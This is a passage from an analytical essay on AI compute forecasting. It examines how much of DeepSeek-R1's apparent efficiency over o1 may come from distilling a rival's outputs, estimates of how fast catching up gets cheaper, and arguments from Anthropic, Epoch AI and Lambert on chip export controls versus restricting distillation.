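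Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 shows how much this can matter. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks, so DeepSeek seems to have been about ten times as efficient.

This apparent efficiency is the product of two numbers:

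apparent efficiency = own efficiency × saving factor

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how the tenfold advantage divides between them, and DeepSeek denies having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. Suppose DeepSeek had then trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as o1, but without a better teacher, so that only its own efficiency carried over:

| Saving factor in R1 | DeepSeek's own efficiency | The larger run would equal an o1-style run of |
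|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from a teacher) | 10 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 (all from a teacher) | 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The same two estimates are therefore consistent with DeepSeek being either far ahead of OpenAI or only level with it, had the two had equal compute. If the estimate for o1 is three times too high or too low, the apparent advantage could be anywhere from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 30.

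Some of the efficiency attributed to DeepSeek itself came from progress across the field. Training methods improved everywhere in the seven months between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and that of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. OpenAI would also have used better methods in a new run, so a forecast that credits DeepSeek alone for them exaggerates its advantage.

### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

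Estimates of catch-up progress have the same problem. They measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For pretraining alone, the usual estimate, based on models up to 2023, is that the compute needed falls threefold each year. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that also counted post-training improvements estimated that it falls about 60-fold a year.

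The analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an Artificial Analysis index. For each of several score levels, it identified the models that had reached the level with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. On a weighted average of the lines, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, or by half every two months. The median line gives 16-fold a year.

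One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. But without those two models, the average was still 44-fold and the median 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection.

Other parts of the criticism still hold. The yearly rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Newer models are also more likely to have trained for the benchmarks in the index, and many of them use more compute when they answer questions, which the analysis doesn't count. The critic still agreed that threefold is too low. After considering other evidence, the analyst's own best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

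If one of these rates held, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about seven months at 60-fold a year, ten months at 16-fold, or just over two years at threefold. The seven-month figure agrees with the average Chinese lag. But the analysis deliberately includes distilled models, because developers who are catching up can normally learn from the models ahead of them. Its rates therefore already include the effect of distillation when applied to a Chinese developer.

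Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Alibaba had distilled the newer model from its largest Qwen3 models, and that figure excludes the compute used to train those larger models. A developer could get a similar reduction in compute for another small model, but not for one meant to be better than every available teacher.

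Separating a developer's own efficiency from the teacher's contribution would require efficiency estimates for models that had no outside teacher. Developers rarely disclose enough to show which models were distilled, so those models are hard to exclude from the data. A forecaster can at least make two calculations for a larger run, one assuming the apparent efficiency carries over in full and one assuming the teacher's possible share disappears.

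### Anthropic, Epoch AI and Lambert on chips and outputs

Anthropic wants the US government to restrict both chip exports to China and distillation. Its policy paper describes compute as the most important ingredient in AI development and argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. More chips let a developer run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which make the chips more useful. The paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge".

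Anthropic also argues that tighter chip controls would make distillation less effective, because developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil well. If so, outputs and chips are complements. Fine-tuning itself needs little compute, since by the earlier estimate a thousand chips could train a model of Kimi K3's size on a million examples within a day. A chip shortage would restrict the experiments that show which outputs help, and the reinforcement learning that follows, more than it would restrict fine-tuning.

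Epoch AI also considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It thinks distillation mainly helps followers catch up, which is consistent with distillation helping less near the frontier. In its view, Chinese developers' ability to compete there in the longer run depends largely on how many chips they can buy, smuggle, rent or make.

Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", meaning that a leading model's outputs can substitute for chips when a developer needs training data. But he doesn't think they can replace the chips needed for reinforcement learning. He argues in Interconnects that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than restricting distillation, which seems almost impossible to prevent completely.

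All three positions imply that extra chips would help a distilling developer considerably, because none treats distillation as merely a floor. They differ mainly on whether restricting outputs as well is worth the trouble. AsiaOne reports that distillation could undercut American chip controls without removing the need for advanced chips, which is consistent with all three.

The November rule reduces compute for developers that relied on rented chips. Suppose it halved the trailing developer's compute, from 0.1 units to 0.05. If distillation triples all compute, effective compute falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If distillation sets a floor, effective compute stays at 0.3, as long as the developer can still do the fine-tuning. If the saving factor shrinks as the student approaches its teacher, effective compute falls only to 0.21, because the factor rises from 3 to about 4 as the student drops further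 behind. In that case, losing chips gives the developer more reason to collect a rival's outputs.
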